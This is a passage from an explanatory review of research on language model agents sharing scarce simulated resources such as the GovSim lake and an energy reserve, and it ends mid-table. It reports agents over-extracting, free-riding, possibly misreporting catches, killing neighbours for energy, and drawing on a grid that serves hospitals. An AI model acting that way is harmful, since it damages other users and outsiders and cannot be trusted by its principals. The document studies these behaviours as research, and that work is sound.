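# Resource scarcity and exploitative behaviour among language model agents

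## Shared resources, scarcity and how language model agents are tested on them

A common-pool resource is one that many users share, where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, aquifers and grazing land are textbook examples. Keeping people out is usually hard. Many of these resources replenish themselves, so a group can use them indefinitely if it takes little enough, but will exhaust them if it takes too much.

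Language model agents can get into the same position. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions with lasting effects, and several agents may share one resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives computing capacity, emergency reserves and rate-limited infrastructure as examples. Researchers have therefore put groups of agents in charge of simulated resources to see whether they limit how much they take.

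Much of the disagreement over the results is about the effect of scarcity. Some researchers think a scarce resource pushes agents towards taking more than their share, cheating or worse. Others think the model and its instructions matter more, expect a moderate shortage to make agents more cooperative, or attribute most collapses to poor coordination with little exploitation. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a smaller resource runs out sooner even if the agents' behaviour doesn't change.

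### A month at the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which many later studies reuse. Its scenarios include a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. In the fishery, which is the easiest to follow, five fishermen named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each fisherman is a language model working from text. In the main tests, all five are copies of the same model, a setup researchers call self-play.

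At the start of each month, every agent receives a prompt containing the rules of the lake, its goal (to earn as much as possible in the long run, at a thousand dollars a tonne) and its memories, which in the first month are a single line giving the stock of fish. The prompt ends with the question of how many tonnes, from 0 to 100, the agent will catch. The model reasons in writing and ends with a number. The five agents submit their numbers privately and at the same time. Each agent gets the full amount it submitted if the lake holds enough fish for all of them; otherwise, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random until the lake is empty.

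A mayor then reads out each catch, the agents discuss it in ordinary English, and each writes down what it should remember. The fish left in the lake double, up to the cap of 100 tonnes, and the next month's prompt includes the new stock. A run ends after twelve months, or earlier if the lake falls below 5 tonnes, after which it never recovers. The agents read only about "many months", not the twelve-month limit. Piatti and colleagues also don't give them a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's, so the model has to decide how much a fisherman should give up now for the sake of later.

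Later versions change what the agents see. In the fishery of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent sees the current population, a label (growing, stable or declining), the lake's capacity and the other agents' previous catches. It also gets a warning when the population drops below 40 percent of capacity, and a stronger one at 20 percent. The warnings make this a somewhat different test from one in which agents have to work out the danger for themselves.

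The arithmetic is short. If S is the stock at the start of a month and H the total catch, next month's stock is

S′ = min(100, 2 × (S − H)).

If the five take 50 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 double to 100, refilling the lake. The sustainable yield is therefore 50 tonnes, the largest total the group can take each round without shrinking the resource over time. That is 10 tonnes each per round, or 600 tonnes for the group over twelve months.

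Now suppose each agent takes 12 tonnes a month. The first month's catch of 60 leaves 40, which grows to 80. The second leaves 20, which grows to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 and get the remaining 40, leaving no fish to reproduce. They have caught 160 tonnes in all, 440 less than if each agent had taken two tonnes less a month.

Piatti and colleagues recompute the limit every month as the largest catch that leaves next month's stock no lower than this month's. Because the fish double, the limit is always half the stock, which is 50 tonnes when the lake holds 100 and 20 when it holds 40. Catching exactly the limit therefore keeps a depleted lake depleted. To get from 40 back to 100, the agents would have to catch less than the limit, for instance by not fishing for a month, which brings the stock to 80, and then taking 30.

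### When the lake is too small

In this fishing game, an agent that catches nothing earns nothing but can still play the next month. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds a requirement that each agent have 7 tonnes of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if those do not cover the gap, it leaves the game permanently. Rehm ran one version with the lake at its full capacity of 100 and two in which the capacity shrinks over the early rounds, to 65 or 56.

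The demand-to-yield ratio, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use for their energy reserve, puts the three lakes on a common scale. It is the amount users want or need per round divided by the sustainable yield, and the resource is scarce when the ratio is above 1. Five agents needing 7 tonnes each have a total demand of 35 tonnes. The full lake yields 50 tonnes, so its ratio is 35/50 = 0.7. At a capacity of 65, the yield is 32.5 and the ratio is just under 1.08. At a capacity of 56, the yield is 28 and the ratio is 1.25.

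The ratio does not show whether a shortage can be avoided. A shortage is avoidable if users can preserve the resource and keep everyone alive by restraining their harvests, and unavoidable if no pattern of harvesting can meet every user's survival need. The shortage in Rehm's middle lake is only just avoidable, because the lake is designed so that the surplus from the early rounds exactly covers the later gap. The shortage in the smallest lake is unavoidable. Its 28 tonnes can feed only four of the five agents at 7 tonnes each, so the group will lose a member unless it has a reserve from outside the lake.

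Tests with similar ratios of need to replenishment can put agents in quite different situations. In the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four agents play households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and has a daytime surplus of 7.25, which leaves a shortfall of 2.75 each, or 11 for the group. In the harshest condition, the shared reserve regains at most 9.17 per round, so the ratio of shortfall to replenishment is 1.2, close to the 1.25 of Rehm's smallest lake. But these households can switch off flexible demand, put their surplus into the reserve or buy from the grid, and none of them dies. The shortage is therefore avoidable, and any depletion of the reserve results from the agents' own choices.

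Shortages can also be avoidable when agents need the resource to survive. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four agents try to stay powered for 13 turns, each using one unit a turn. In the scarcest setting, all four survive if each draws 2.5 units from a shared battery. But each agent may draw up to 5 units in one turn, so two greedy agents can use up everyone's margin almost immediately.

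### Different things called scarcity

Rehm shrinks the resource, while other researchers slow its regrowth. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues hold demand at 11 kilowatt-hours and lower only the growth rate, so that the reserve's maximum regrowth per round falls from 13.75 to 9.17 kilowatt-hours. Their reserve follows the logistic rule, the standard model of a living stock, in which growth is slow when the stock is nearly empty or nearly full and peaks at half capacity. The peak is rK/4, where r is the growth rate and K is the capacity. To separate the effects of shortage from those of slow recovery, they also tested fast regrowth with a demand of 16.2 kilowatt-hours, which gives the same ratio of demand to maximum regrowth, 1.2. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also use logistic regrowth in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, where agents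 consume a fixed amount each round and starve when their wealth falls below zero.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested a harsher form of scarcity, a low starting stock, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. They placed two agents side by side in a grid world with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Standing still used one unit per step and moving used two. Because the energy did not regrow, restraint could not preserve a future supply. Each agent had only its own dwindling store, so strictly speaking there was no common pool.

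Scarcity can also mean too few places. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents running small language models choose each round whether to try for a resource with between one and six places or to hold back. When more agents try than there are places, the system overloads and the agents that held back score the point. All the places are available again in the next round, so overuse does not reduce later supply. Unlike fishing less to preserve a stock, holding back here is a bet on what the other agents will do.

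Agents can also share a budget of turns or of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as using roughly 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *PACE* (2026) calculates how many tokens each agent has left to think with per turn by subtracting the instructions and message histories from the total budget, then dividing by the number of agents times the number of rounds. If five agents share 10,000 tokens over two rounds and the instructions and histories take up 2,000, each agent has 800 tokens per turn. Talking uses up part of a token budget, whereas in the fishery it helps agents agree on a limit without reducing the stock of fish.

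"Agents under scarcity" can refer to agents sharing a resource that regrows slowly, is small or has already run out, agents queuing for access, or agents using up a fixed budget. In any of these settings, researchers can also make the agents need the resource to survive. A result from one setting is some evidence about the others, but I would not expect it to hold fully in, say, a setting where the resource never regrows.

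### Ways of exploiting a shared resource

An exploitative strategy is one in which an agent gains by over-extraction, defection, theft, attack, deception or harm to outsiders. These acts are very different, and the lake example helps to distinguish them.

Over-extraction means taking more in total than the resource can replace. It can happen without any agent intending it, for example when five agents each take 12 tonnes because they got the sum wrong. It is also easy to mismeasure. The over-usage score that Piatti and colleagues report counts a catch only if one agent alone exceeds the limit for the entire group. Five agents each taking 12 tonnes from a full lake would score zero that month, although they would empty the lake in three months at that rate. Rehm found that a single agent almost never exceeded the group limit with newer models, and instead counted the share of rounds in which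 the total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity.

Defection means taking a private gain at the group's expense when joint restraint would leave everyone better off. Suppose four agents take their 10 tonnes and John takes 20. The lake drops to 80 tonnes, and the group must cut its next catch to 30 tonnes, or 6 each, to bring it back. Over the two months, John catches 26 tonnes instead of the 20 he would have caught if everyone had shown restraint, while each of the others catches 16. The group's total catch is 10 tonnes lower. If all five agents took 20 tonnes, the lake would be empty in the first month.

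Agents can steal from or attack each other only if the simulation lets them act on each other directly, which the fishermen in Piatti and colleagues' GovSim cannot do. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent can kill a neighbour and take its energy, so a single action is both attack and theft. Deception requires hidden information. GovSim normally publishes every catch, but it can also keep catches secret, which allows an agent that landed 20 tonnes to tell the meeting it landed 10. To test whether agents will harm outsiders, Mohammadi and Yavari include a power grid that gives an agent 10 units of energy each time it is tapped. The agents are told explicitly that the grid serves hospitals and homes.

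The actions available to agents therefore limit what a study can find. The agents playing fishermen in GovSim had no way to steal, so the absence of theft is not evidence of good character.

### Same catch, smaller lake

If a researcher shrinks the lake and it collapses, the cause can be behavioural or mechanical. A behavioural effect is a change in what agents do because the resource is scarcer. A mechanical effect is a worse outcome that arises when agents behave as before but the resource is smaller or grows more slowly. The table shows the lake over three rounds under a few fixed catches, leaving survival aside.

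| Capacity (tonnes) | Total catch per round | Stock, round 1 | Stock, round 2 | Stock, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 (7 each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 56 | 35 (7 each) | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| 56 | 50 (10 each) | 56 | 12 | collapsed |
| 56 | 25 (5 each) | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The agents behave the same way in the top two rows, but the lake goes from permanently full to nearly empty, which is the mechanical effect alone. If the smaller lake leads the agents to take 10 tonnes each, a behavioural effect adds to the mechanical one and the lake collapses a round sooner. If it leads them to take 5 tonnes each, the behavioural effect works in the opposite direction and the lake survives.

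Rehm's figures include a case in which over-extraction rose almost purely because the lake shrank. In the runs without law-making, five copies of GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, landed 70 percent of the 600 tonnes that a full lake can yield over twelve rounds. That is 35 tonnes a round, exactly what they needed, and they never over-extracted. In the lake that shrank to 65, they lasted eight rounds and landed 46.8 percent of the same 600 tonnes, or about 35 tonnes a round. The share of rounds with over-extraction rose from zero to a half while the average catch stayed the same, so the over-extraction score alone would make it look as if scarcity had made these agents greedier.

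However, Rehm built that lake so that a group could get through by planning ahead, and these groups did not manage it. Carrying on as before can be a serious failure, though a different one from turning on each other.

Studies that report catch in tonnes and studies that report fishing effort can reach different conclusions about whether a group's behaviour changed as the stock shrank. When a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, a group that always takes 50 tonnes and a group that always takes half the stock have the same catch. If the stock falls to 56 tonnes, the second group takes only 28, which looks like restraint when measured in tonnes even though the group is following the same rule. In the fishery of Gupta and colleagues, agents choose an effort, and the catch is proportional to effort times stock, so a steady effort brings in less as the stock falls.

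### Ruin, and how communities avoid it

All these simulations draw on a worry that the ecologist Garrett Hardin set out in a 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons". Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, since each gains by grazing as much as possible while all of them need the land to last. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won a Nobel prize for the work, studied real commons. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) recount in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* that Ostrom compared shared resources in Japan, Switzerland, Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere, found communities that had sustained theirs through their own institutions, and drew eight design principles from them. An institution here is a rule, norm or procedure governing who may take what, who checks, and what follows a breach. Hardin conceded part of the point in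 1998 and narrowed the claim to the "unmanaged commons". The lake in GovSim is somewhere between a managed and an unmanaged commons. Its fishermen have a monthly meeting and a public record of catches but no power to fine or exclude anyone, and most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake.

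## What game theory and experiments with people predict about scarcity

Scarcity can change agents' behaviour only if it gives them a reason to act differently, and the most obvious reason is that a shortage might increase what they gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this idea on the GovSim lake. Whether the gain from cheating increases depends on what has become scarce.

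### When restraint pays

Start with a full lake of 100 tonnes, five fishermen and fish that double every month. Four of the fishermen take 10 tonnes each, month after month, and Luke is deciding whether to do the same. Luke cares only about his own catch and has a discount factor of d, so 10 tonnes next month are worth 10d tonnes now. Keeping to 10 tonnes indefinitely is worth

10 + 10d + 10d² + 10d³ + … = 10/(1 − d).

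Alternatively, Luke can take all 60 tonnes that the others leave. No fish then remain to breed, so he never gets any more. Restraint is at least as good for him if 10/(1 − d) is at least 60, which requires a d of at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Restraint is worth 100 tonnes when d is 0.9, but only about 33 when d is 0.7.

If the lake shrinks to 56 tonnes and the fish regrow at the same rate, a fair share falls to 5.6 tonnes and the others leave 33.6, which is still six times as much. Both amounts shrink by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 5/6 and a selfish fisherman has no new reason to empty the lake.

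Slower regrowth raises the threshold for d at which restraint pays. If the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 instead of 2, the group has to leave two thirds of a full lake in the water, and a fair share drops to 6.67 tonnes. Because the other four now take less, a fisherman who grabs everything left gets 73.3 tonnes, 11 times the fair share, and the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, with N fishermen and a monthly growth factor of g, restraint pays if d is at least N/(N + g − 1). The lake's capacity does not affect this threshold. The table also gives the demand-to-yield ratio for fishermen who each need 7 tonnes a month, as Rehm's do.

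| Lake | Fair share (tonnes) | Grab (tonnes) | Restraint pays if d is at least | Demand-to-yield ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 100, five fishermen, stock doubles | 10 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Capacity 56, five fishermen, stock doubles | 5.6 | 33.6 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Capacity 100, ten fishermen, stock doubles | 5 | 55 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| Capacity 100, five fishermen, stock grows by half | 6.67 | 73.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
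| Capacity 100, five fishermen, stock grows by a fifth | 3.33 | 86.7 | 0.96 | 2.10 |

Scarcity, measured by the demand-to-yield ratio, is greater in the 56-tonne lake than in the lake that grows by half, but restraint takes less patience in the 56-tonne lake. Two experiments can therefore have the same ratio but give their agents quite different incentives.

A low stock that can still recover doesn't raise the threshold either. Suppose the five have fished a 100-tonne lake down to 40. They agree to rest it for a month, which lets the stock grow to 80, then take 6 tonnes each the next month and 10 each from then on. The temptation to break the agreement is greatest in the second month, when Luke could take 56 tonnes. From that point, sticking to the plan is worth 6 + 10d/(1 − d), which equals 56 when d is 5/6, the same threshold as before.

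### What the threshold takes for granted

The calculation compares restraint only with cheating that kills the lake. Smaller cheating can benefit the cheater at any discount factor if the others tolerate it. John's 20-tonne catch, for instance, gained him 10 tonnes in one month and lost him only 4 while the lake refilled, so he gains overall even if he is perfectly patient. To deter this, the others have to threaten something worse than just repairing the damage.

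Restraint also depends on the players not knowing which month is the last. In a known final month, nobody has a reason to leave fish behind. In the month before it, a tonne left in the lake becomes two tonnes that all five players will try to catch, or 0.4 tonnes each on average, so a player does better to catch it now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. GovSim prevents this by hiding the twelve-month limit. d can also be read as the chance that the game continues for another month, so a d of 5/6 means an expected six months of fishing, and 10/11 means eleven.

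Luke's choice also depends on whether he believes the others will hold back. If they are about to empty the lake, asking for 10 tonnes gets him about 10, while asking for everything gets him about 20. But if he is patient, he doesn't need much confidence in them. At a d of 0.95 in the doubling lake, restraint is worth trying if he sees at least a 7 percent chance that the other four will keep to their shares for good. When the stock grows by half, he needs an 18 percent chance. Luke therefore needs more trust as well as more patience when the stock regrows slowly, but shrinking the lake in proportion again makes no difference.

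In 1980, David Levhari and Leonard Mirman modelled two countries that fish the same waters. Each country sets its catch by the current stock alone, so neither can threaten to punish the other for past catches. A stock of y left in the sea grows to y^α, where α is between 0 and 1, and a country values an extra tonne more when its catch is small. A single owner would leave a fraction αd of the fish, where d is the discount factor, while two rivals leave αd/(2 − αd) between them. If αd is 0.8, the owner leaves 80 percent and the rivals leave 67 percent. The rivals over-fish, but neither fraction depends on how many fish there are. When the stock falls, both countries catch fewer tonnes but the same share of the stock, so scarcity does not change how they behave in this model.

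Prajit Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1993 that games of this kind do not always lead to over-fishing. Under other assumptions, rivals can reach an equilibrium that leaves more fish than a single owner would, though the result is still inefficient.

An agent that took GovSim's goal of long-run earnings literally would have a d close to 1, so it should hold back in every lake in the table unless it was nearly sure that the others would not. If language model agents still take more as regrowth slows, miscalculation, distrust or habits picked up from human writing would explain it better than the extra profit from cheating.

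### When a fair share is not enough to live on

So far, Luke could live on any share, however small. In Rehm's lake of 56 tonnes, a fair share is 5.6 tonnes a month, but each agent needs 7 to stay in the game. Once an agent's savings no longer cover the difference, it drops out and loses the endless series of catches that made restraint worth 10/(1 − d).

Suppose Luke has saved w tonnes and wants to stay in the game as long as possible. If he lives on a fair share, he lasts about w/1.4 months. If he grabs the 33.6 tonnes that the others leave, he lasts about (33.6 + w)/7 months. The two are equal when he has saved 8.4 tonnes, which covers six months of shortfall. With less than that, he lasts longer by grabbing, however patient he is. In a lake of 65 tonnes, the shortfall is only half a tonne a month, so restraint is the better plan once he has saved 3 tonnes.

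Shrinking the lake does not affect the case for restraint until a fair share falls below the 7 tonnes an agent needs to survive. Below that point, an agent that holds back will slowly starve unless it has savings or another agent drops out. The 56-tonne lake can feed four, so a fisherman with slightly more saved than the rest might wait for others to drop out. On this account, if researchers reduce a resource step by step, over-extraction should jump at the survival line rather than rise steadily.

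### Experiments with people

People in laboratory commons games respond to slow regrowth roughly as the lake model predicts. In one experiment, participants drew from a shared pool that grew by either 20 or 50 percent between rounds. Groups with the faster-growing pool came closer to the best earnings available to them, and their members' harvests were more equal. In two other experiments, people also cooperated more when regrowth was fast. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* combines a model with a laboratory test. In the model, a high enough regrowth rate removes the dilemma and a lower one leads to depletion. In the laboratory, groups needed both good regrowth and enough members who were willing to follow a costly rule.

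Experiments give less support to the lake model's prediction that restraint is harder with more fishermen. Five of seven experiments that varied group size found no significant effect. These groups nearly always had fewer than ten members, so large groups might still behave differently.

According to the model, the size of the pool should not matter. In practice it affects people's behaviour, though not always in the same direction. In a 20-round game, university students each had an endowment to spend on harvesting a pool that regrew. The pool was scarce if it held less than the group's combined endowments. The students' harvests roughly followed the highest rate at which the pool would last all 20 rounds, so they took less from scarce pools. The adjustment was imperfect, but abundant pools were no more likely to survive than scarce ones.

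Farmers in rural Colombia reacted differently in a game where everyone received what they asked for if the pool could cover all the requests, and nothing if it couldn't. The experimenters cut the pool by different amounts, either suddenly or gradually. A moderate cut made no significant difference. A deep and lasting cut led the farmers to ask for more, but the change became significant only after more than ten rounds, so it would not have shown up in an experiment of five or six rounds.

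Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, also worked with Colombian farmers, who took water in turn from upstream to downstream. Some groups played four rounds each with 20, 60 and then 100 units of water, and others played the same rounds in reverse order. With more water, upstream farmers took more units but a smaller share of the total. Whether scarcity appears to make them restrained or greedy therefore depends on whether a researcher counts units or shares. Upstream farmers who had already played the rounds with little water also took more in later rounds than those who had started with plenty.

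Two experiments with people who depend on a commons found less cooperation under scarcity. Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, had Ethiopian forest users play a game about cutting trees in a communal forest, and those who faced a scarce forest cooperated less. *Does Scarcity Exacerbate the Tragedy of the Commons?* found that local fishermen facing scarcity extracted more than the Nash equilibrium, the point at which each player does the best they can given what the others do. These fishermen would have earned more by taking less, so the selfish pursuit of profit cannot explain their behaviour.

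One possible reason for the split is that the farmers, forest users and fishermen lived off a commons, while the students did not. Another is that people often don't know how much of a dwindling real resource is left. In all 16 experiments that made the size of the pool uncertain, people harvested more. Harvests also rose in a game where the stock doubled on average, as in GovSim, but the growth factor varied between 1.25 and 2.5. In three of five other experiments, however, people conserved more when they knew a shock might destroy part or all of the resource. In one of these games, the extra caution disappeared once groups could steal from each other.

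### Spite among Namibian herders

Over-extraction is profitable for somebody. In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) tested whether scarcity also makes people harm others when they gain nothing from it. They compared herders who share grazing land in two areas of southern Namibia, one where the land produces plenty of fodder and one where it produces little. The difference comes from geology, so the herders did not cause it by overgrazing.

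The herders played the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous players can each reduce the other's income without gaining any money. Long exposure to scarcity was associated with more destruction. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, reports that herders in the poorer area destroyed a partner's money about twice as often, even though it cost them some of their own.

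The herders also played a public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot benefit everyone, and cooperation was very similar in the two areas. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can gain substantially from it, but turn spiteful when they have nothing to gain together and worry about falling behind. If so, scarcity could make agents more willing to attack each other without changing how they harvest. A simulation in which agents can only harvest would not show this. The evidence is limited because the herders had lived with poor land for years and the two areas may differ in other ways.

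Scarcity can also make people more helpful. In a foraging experiment, participants were more willing to interrupt what they were doing to help someone else when their surroundings were poor, because they gave up less by stopping. *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) reviews the recent research and describes its findings as mixed.

Some of these reactions may carry over to language models, because the models learn from human writing, including accounts of hoarding, famine and people helping each other through hard times. The effect of the order in which farmers experienced scarcity is the easiest to look for, since GovSim's agents keep written memories from month to month. The Namibian result is less likely to carry over, because a prompt can describe ten years of poor grazing but can't give a model the experience of living through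 them. Participants in most of these games also had real money at stake, unlike the models.

### Learning agents without language

Researchers studied scarcity in artificial agents well before language models could play these games. Their agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they started by acting at random and gradually learned to repeat actions that earned a reward.

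Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two reinforcement learning agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple earned a point and reappeared after a fixed delay. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. They fired more when apples were slow to return or when removal lasted longer.

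This is a behavioural effect of scarcity in the strict sense, because the researchers changed only the environment and the agents behaved differently. It concerns attack rather than over-extraction. Apples in Gathering come back after the same delay however many the agents eat, so there is no stock to preserve. This also explains why agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, even though patience favours restraint in the lake calculation. Restraint in the lake is rewarded later, whereas in Gathering it is attacking that takes time now and brings undisturbed apples afterwards. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack, because one agent could not collect the apples fast enough to need more of them.

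Larger networks also attacked more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, hunting together was harder to learn, and larger networks cooperated more. I don't expect this effect to carry over to simulations like Masumori and Ikegami's, where a language model attacks by choosing an action and needs no practice at aiming.

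*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made the regrowth of apples depend on the harvest. An empty spot had a 10 percent chance per step of growing a new apple if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1 percent chance if one or two did, and no chance if none did. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. That fits the lake formula, in which the sole owner of a doubling stock needs a d of only 1/2 to harvest sustainably.

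Twelve agents training together went through three stages. For about the first 900 episodes they were clumsy, and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Their harvests began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, when they learned to use a beam to remove a rival for 25 steps. They first did this when apples were very scarce, then when apples were increasingly plentiful. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any moment, and the apples lasted. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

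In a further test, only one of the twelve could fire. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, earnings became more unequal on maps that had walled areas with a single entrance.

These agents learned to attack when resources were scarce because of their own overuse, and later attacked even when resources were plentiful. Unlike Leibo and colleagues, Perolat and colleagues did not vary scarcity directly, so their experiment is weaker evidence that scarcity causes attacks. It does show that violence can keep a resource stock healthy. If a study of language model agents measures only how long the resource lasts, researchers could mistake a group that has driven out its competitors for one that has learned to share. Perolat and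 colleagues avoided this by also scoring equality and peace, with peace based on the number of agents still in play at each step.

How these agents learned their behaviour is much less likely to carry over to language model agents. They needed hundreds of episodes to learn that a beam was useful, and they could not bargain or make promises. A language model agent usually reads the rules before its first move and can often talk to the others, and communication helps people a great deal in commons games. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit", not through conscious deliberation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, in which language models write the policies that agents then follow in Gathering. A model can therefore work out a strategy in advance instead of learning it by trial and error.

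## The view that scarcity itself causes over-extraction

The simplest explanation for a drained resource is that there was too little of it to begin with. On this view, agents that look after a plentiful resource will over-extract from a scarce one, even when their instructions are the same. This is hard to test because the scarce version of a simulation usually differs from the plentiful one in other ways. The best evidence is the energy study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published in July 2026, because its main conditions differ only in how fast the shared reserve regrows.

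### Four households and a reserve

All four households in a run are copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). Each run lasts 24 rounds, though the agents aren't told this, and there were ten runs per model in each condition.

During the day, each household divides its surplus energy between its own battery and the shared reserve, which loses 5 percent of whatever is added to it. At night, each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours, of which 3 are flexible demand that it can switch off in part or in full. Its battery covers as much of the remaining demand as it can, and the household may request the shortfall from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, every household receives the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

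The prompt tells each household to maintain its own supply throughout the run while limiting both grid purchases and switching off. It also warns that drawing heavily on the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but it doesn't ask anyone to cooperate or to preserve the reserve. The households can't talk or see each other's choices, though they do see the reserve's level and expected inflow. In the harshest condition, the first prompt gives the inflow as 9.17 kilowatt-hours. A quarter of that is 2.29, less than the 2.75 each household is short every night, so an agent that did the division could foresee the shortfall.

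If S is the reserve at the start of a day, K its capacity, r the regrowth rate and G the households' contributions, the reserve before nightfall is

min(K, S + rS(1 − S/K) + 0.95G).

Capacity starts at 60. It falls slightly with use, and falls faster when the reserve ends a night below 30 percent of capacity. Every run begins with the reserve half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

The main outcome is the reserve gap, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues averaged over the 24 rounds. Each round's gap is the amount by which the reserve ended below half its current capacity, divided by that halfway level. Rounds that ended at or above the halfway level count as zero, and a reserve that was empty throughout would score 1.

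| Demand-to-yield ratio | Regrowth rate r | Peak regrowth (kWh) | Gap, GPT | Gap, Gemini | Gap, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs ended with a nearly empty reserve. The households themselves bore the cost of this depletion, since at least 93 percent of their grid purchases fell in the second half of the run.

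The effect doesn't require slow recovery either. When regrowth was fast and demand was higher, with the ratio again at 1.2, the gaps were even larger, at 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok.

### The reserve could have lasted

At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak regrowth by only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, or 0.46 per household. Allowing for wear on the reserve, each household would have had to cut about 0.5 of its 3 flexible kilowatt-hours.

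Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this with two computed benchmarks. In both, a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid counts as twice as bad as one switched off, and each household contributes a fixed fraction of its surplus, switches off a fixed fraction of its flexible demand and requests a fixed fraction of its remaining shortfall. The social-planner benchmark uses the one policy that is best for all four households together. In the open-access benchmark, each household chooses what is best for itself given what the others do, and ignores the damage to them.

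With a discount factor of 0.95, neither benchmark leaves any reserve gap in the four main conditions. The planner's result confirms that the depletion was avoidable. The open-access result is more surprising, because purely selfish households would also have kept the reserve healthy if they cared enough about later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.90, they still preserve it at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0 but drain it at 1.1 and 1.2. As in the lake calculation, restraint requires more patience when regrowth is slower. This gives the scarcity view a possible mechanism, in which moderately impatient agents have good reason to drain a reserve only when it regrows slowly.

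More thinking should have helped if the agents' only problem was failing to think far enough ahead. To test this, the researchers repeated the harshest condition with the models set to a higher reasoning effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, a large improvement. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was significant. On average, all three models still let the reserve drop below the halfway level at some point.

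Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) compare that finding with another, in which reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models did. They suggest that better reasoning makes a model more likely to do whatever the stated payoffs reward. In the energy study, the stated goal was a household's own supply over the whole run. An intact reserve serves that goal well, so if they are right, all three models should have improved.

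### What a fixed request would do

None of this yet shows that scarcity changed what the agents did. A household that ignored the reserve would store all its surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever its battery couldn't cover, at every regrowth rate. Four such households would follow the same policy in every condition, so any difference in outcome between conditions would be mechanical rather than behavioural.

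In the study's equations at a ratio of 1.0, every battery starts with 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so the four request only 1 kilowatt-hour in total on the first night, and the reserve rises from 30 to 40. From then on they request 11 a night, slightly more than regrows, and the reserve falls. After 24 rounds it holds 29.6 kilowatt-hours, just above the halfway level of 29.2. The reserve gap is therefore zero, but two more rounds would have taken the reserve below that level.

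At a ratio of 1.1, the same households cross the halfway level in round 8 and empty the reserve in round 20. At 1.2, this happens in rounds 5 and 14. The households behave the same way at each ratio, although the sharp break between 1.0 and 1.1 looks as if their conduct changed.

| Condition | Gap, fixed full request | Gap, open access with a discount factor of 0.90 | Gap, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
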